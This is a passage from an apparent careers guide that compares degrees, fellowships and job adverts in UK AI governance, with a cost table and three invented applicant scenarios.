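Overseas students may also be ineligible for some jobs. According to the AI Security Institute's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, people in non-technical roles must meet the civil service nationality rules, for example through Commonwealth citizenship or EU settled status. AISI sponsors visas for technical staff. Security checks for some jobs also usually require at least two years of recent UK residence, and the MPhil lasts only nine months. The adviser advert allows for exceptions, but overseas students should check the rules before counting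 on this route.

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, named no degree in its March 2026 advert for a *Policy Advisor; Online Safety*. Applicants needed experience of at least one of three things: policy analysis or drafting, drawing conclusions from evidence, and writing reports. MPhil essays would help with the last two. The job concerns harmful online content rather than AI in general, but it was the closest vacancy the search found at a regulator.

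The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches how AI and data affect society, advertised two research assistant jobs in summer 2026. The *Research Assistant (Social and Economic Policy & Public Participation and Research Practice)* job required strong skills in social science, policy or economic research, which could come from a bachelor's or master's degree, and some experience of work like interviewing or running workshops. The *Research Assistant (Emerging Technology and Industry Practice)* job required skills in data science, machine learning or computational social science. An MPhil graduate would fit the first job better, though one who had written only philosophical essays might struggle to show research skills for either.

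Published work matters more at The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. In August 2026 it was hiring a research associate on technology and security, at a salary of £45,000 to £50,000. Applicants needed a relevant degree or equivalent experience, professional research experience, and a developing record of academic publications or policy reports. Publishing part of the dissertation could help an MPhil student get this kind of job.

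The search found no junior governance job at an AI company. Anthropic's *Policy Advisor, UK* required at least seven years of policy experience but only a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience. Google DeepMind's *Emerging Impacts Manager* (2026) required five years in AI ethics and safety, and preferred but did not require a master's. Its *Researcher, Frontier Strategy & Governance* (2026) also asked for five years of experience, though the company would consider people early in their careers. The MPhil may help someone reach these jobs eventually, but most graduates would probably have to work elsewhere first.

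### The advice from 80,000 Hours

*Technical governance* is a 2026 guide from 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on careers with a large social impact. It describes a quantitative background, especially in computer science or machine learning, as the main requirement for technical governance. The level required is lower than many people expect. A bachelor's degree in computer science or a master's in machine learning is often highly valued in Washington, and explaining technical ideas clearly often matters more than doing frontier research.

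The guide illustrates the need for these skills with US controls on advanced chips. In October 2022 the government restricted exports of chips above a certain performance level. Within months Nvidia was selling Chinese customers a chip with the same underlying design but one changed specification that put it just under the limit. Officials had agreed on what they wanted, but they needed people who understood chips well enough to foresee such a workaround.

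For people who need more experience, 80,000 Hours recommends fellowships and internships as among the best ways into policy work, particularly for those with a technical background. It also suggests that one widely read analysis of a specific problem can establish someone's credibility. MPhil students could turn a dissertation on a narrow question into such an analysis.

However, the advice covers only part of AI governance. Its examples are mostly American, and it mostly describes work on severe risks from the most capable models. Someone who wants to work on biased hiring software, or on how a benefits office uses AI, would need different advice.

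There is also a good case for training in ethics, law and social science. An engineer can measure bias in a lending model, but the measurement doesn't settle how large a gap between ethnic groups the law should allow, or who should have to prove whether a decision was fair. Interviews with rejected borrowers might reveal problems that don't appear in the data. Ofcom's policy staff work with lawyers, economists and researchers as well as technologists, and Google DeepMind's governance team includes people from political science, economics and history.

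The MPhil provides only some of this training, mainly in ethics.

### Technical and policy degrees

Students who want programming and ethics in one degree could consider Northeastern University London's *MSc Artificial Intelligence and Ethics*. Judging by the module titles in an April 2025 list, it has 75 credits of computing, 45 of ethics and responsible AI, and a 60-credit dissertation project. The computing modules are all compulsory and include programming, data analysis, machine learning and language processing. Graduates should be able to build and test simple models, which the Cambridge degree doesn't require. But no module has law or policy in its title.

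Students probably get the most policy practice on Cambridge's MPhil in Public Policy. According to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Curriculum*, everyone studies statistics, economics, politics and policy analysis, and attends sessions on policy writing, media interviews and negotiation. Students can choose a track with a work placement. Towards the end of the year, they spend five days in teams on a current problem for a client such as the World Bank and write a 12-page report with their recommendations. The course provides several things the ethics MPhil lacks, but no core module is specifically about AI, so a student would have to bring it in through the dissertation.

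Cambridge's MPhil in Technology Policy is harder to enter without a scientific background. Cambridge Judge Business School requires a First in science or engineering, or a solid quantitative background from another subject, and prefers applicants with at least a year's work experience. Students do a group project and visit Brussels as part of a module on European policy. Graduates go into many kinds of work. An older version of the school's *From MPhil to a career at the forefront of science and technology* reported that many went to consultancies such as McKinsey and Deloitte.

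The new MPhil in Digital Policy may be the closest alternative for people who want to work on AI policy. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *MPhil in Digital Policy* describes a course that combines political science, economics, law and computer science. Students learn basic data science, write policy briefings and simulate negotiations between governments, companies and campaigners. However, Prospects' *Digital Policy* states that applicants should normally have at least two years of professional experience. The ethics MPhil has no such requirement, so it is more accessible to people coming straight from a first degree.

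Older online advice was more favourable to master's degrees. *US Policy Master's Degrees*, a guide for people seeking policy careers in the United States, said a graduate degree was often necessary at federal agencies and think tanks, but recommended working for one to three years first. The guide covers American courses that usually last two years and include a summer internship, so it is a poor basis for choosing a nine-month British degree now. Still, it usefully distinguishes academic degrees, which prepare students for research, from practitioner degrees, which prepare them for policy jobs, and the ethics MPhil is clearly academic.

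### The part-time master's, fellowships and the PhD

CFI's part-time MSt in AI Ethics and Society lets people study without leaving their jobs. Students spend four separate weeks in Cambridge and do the rest online. The University of Cambridge's *MSt in AI Ethics and Society* gives a planned intake of about 65 and an average of four applicants per place. The course normally requires a 2:1, but relevant professional experience can make up for a lower result. Many applicants come from technology companies, and others from the public sector, finance or health. Such classmates could be more useful job-search contacts than people who have just finished a first degree.

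A fellowship or visiting post gives people experience of governance work itself. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) employs research scholars for a year to do research, advise policymakers or start new projects. Some have been seconded to government. GovAI's *Research Scholar* sets no educational requirement, but the most promising candidates usually have a graduate degree or relevant professional experience. Applicants also need some familiarity with AI governance. The MPhil could therefore help someone get one of these posts, though a few years of relevant work might help just as much.

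GovAI also runs shorter fellowships. *Research Manager (UK Fellowships)*, a GovAI job advert, reports that around 90% of participants were very likely to recommend the fellowship and thought it much more valuable for their careers than what they would otherwise have done. This is better evidence than a few testimonials, but it comes from recruitment material and relies on participants' guesses about how their careers would have gone without the fellowship. GovAI also chooses people who were likely to do well anyway.

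BlueDot Impact's Frontier AI Governance course takes six days full-time, or longer part-time. It covers the most advanced AI systems, the main debates about governing them and ways into the field. 80,000 Hours lists former students at GovAI, the US research organisation RAND and the policy teams of AI companies, but some may have been heading for those jobs anyway. The course can't replace a degree or a job, but it is a quick way to find out whether the subject appeals. The Horizon Institute for Public Service runs Emerging Tech Policy, a free careers website for people who want to work in the US government.

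The ethics MPhil most clearly suits people who want a PhD, because it includes a dissertation and individual supervision. Technology Policy is not a research degree and has no link to the business school's PhD, although some graduates have gone on to doctorates elsewhere. Public Policy has a research track, and Cambridge will start a PhD in Public Policy in October 2027. That route may suit people whose research questions are more about government than ethics.

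A PhD takes at least three more years, and none of the junior jobs described above requires one. A PhD is more useful for specialist research. Google DeepMind required applicants for its *AI Ethics and Safety Policy Researcher* role (2026) to have a PhD or equivalent experience, and publications in leading journals or conferences.

### The main options side by side

The costs below are for tuition only unless the table states otherwise.

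| Route | Length | Cost | Technical content | Policy practice | Published outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPhil in Ethics of AI, Data and Algorithms | 9 months | About £35,000 (UK) or £60,000 (overseas), with living costs | Recommended short module; no required programming | Some debates and simulations | Testimonials; no totals found |
| MSc Artificial Intelligence and Ethics, Northeastern | 3 semesters | No fee found | 75 of 180 credits | None in module titles | None found |
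| MPhil in Public Policy | 3 terms | £45,144, or £60,039 with living costs | Statistics | Briefings, negotiation, client exercise, optional placement | None found |
| MPhil in Technology Policy | 9 months | £42,468 in 2026/27 | Quantitative background needed for entry | Group project, Brussels visit | List of main employers |
| MPhil in Digital Policy | 9 months, or 18 part-time | No fee found | Data science in R or Python | Briefings, simulated negotiations | None found |
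| MSt in AI Ethics and Society | 2 years part-time | Fee on course page, plus travel and accommodation | Introduction to how AI works | Policy comparison, impact assessment | None found |
| GovAI Research Scholar | 12 months | Typically pays £75,000 to £95,000 in London | Depends on the project | Can include advising policymakers | Alumni employers |
| BlueDot Frontier AI Governance | 6 days, or longer part-time | No price found | Overview of advanced AI | Governance debates | Alumni employers |

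The fee for Public Policy comes from the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Course Fees*. Public Policy and Technology Policy each charge home and overseas students the same fee. UK students would probably pay much less for the ethics MPhil. If its total cost for them is about £35,000, subtracting nine months of living costs leaves roughly £20,000 for tuition. The same calculation gives about £45,000 for overseas students, so they would save little or nothing by choosing the ethics MPhil over the other two.

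### Three applicants

These invented examples all involve UK students. The cost for each student is tuition plus nine months of lost salary before tax. It excludes living costs because people pay for rent and food whether they study or work.

The philosophy graduate has a First, no professional experience and the offer of an ordinary office job at £30,000. They can already write a long argument, but they lack technical knowledge and experience of policy work. The ethics MPhil would cost them about £42,500 (£20,000 in tuition and £22,500 in lost pay). It would teach them about AI and probably improve their chances of a PhD place, but they would spend much of the year practising a skill they already have.

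For graduates who want a PhD in AI ethics, the MPhil is the best fit. Those who want a policy job should first apply for posts like Ofcom's and take a short course while they apply. If that fails, Northeastern's degree would teach them programming, while the Public Policy degree would teach them economics and policy writing. The Public Policy degree would cost about £67,600 in fees and lost pay. Its students typically have two to five years' work experience, so a new graduate may find it harder to get in.

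The computer scientist has a First, earns £50,000 as a software engineer and wants to work on rules for advanced AI. They already have the skills that 80,000 Hours describes as scarce, but they lack knowledge of how government works and some proof that they can write for people without technical training.

They could start with BlueDot's part-time course and publish an analysis of a problem they understand well, then apply to GovAI. As a research scholar on a typical London salary, they would earn at least £25,000 more for the year, though they might not get the post. The Technology Policy degree would cost them about £80,000 in fees and lost pay, and the ethics MPhil about £57,500. They would also lose nine months of engineering experience while AI is changing quickly. Either degree makes more sense after some unsuccessful applications, or if they want to move into research on ethics.

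The civil servant earns £47,355, the bottom of AISI's Strategy Associate range, and has several years of policy experience but little knowledge of AI. Leaving for the ethics MPhil would cost about £20,000 in tuition, £35,500 in salary and £10,300 in employer pension contributions, or nearly £66,000 altogether. They would also miss out on nine months of the policy experience that employers like Anthropic want.

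The MSt would let them keep their salary and apply what they learn to their job. For the next intake, the four weeks in Cambridge are spread between September 2027 and September 2028 and take up 20 working days. AISI staff get at least 25 days of annual leave, so without study leave the course could use up most of a year's holiday. They would also have to write about 30,500 words alongside a full-time job, compared with 24,000 on the MPhil. It is worth asking their department for time off and help with the fee before applying.

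They may not need a degree at all. If they have worked in a central strategy team, they could apply now for a job like Strategy Associate and learn about AI while doing it.
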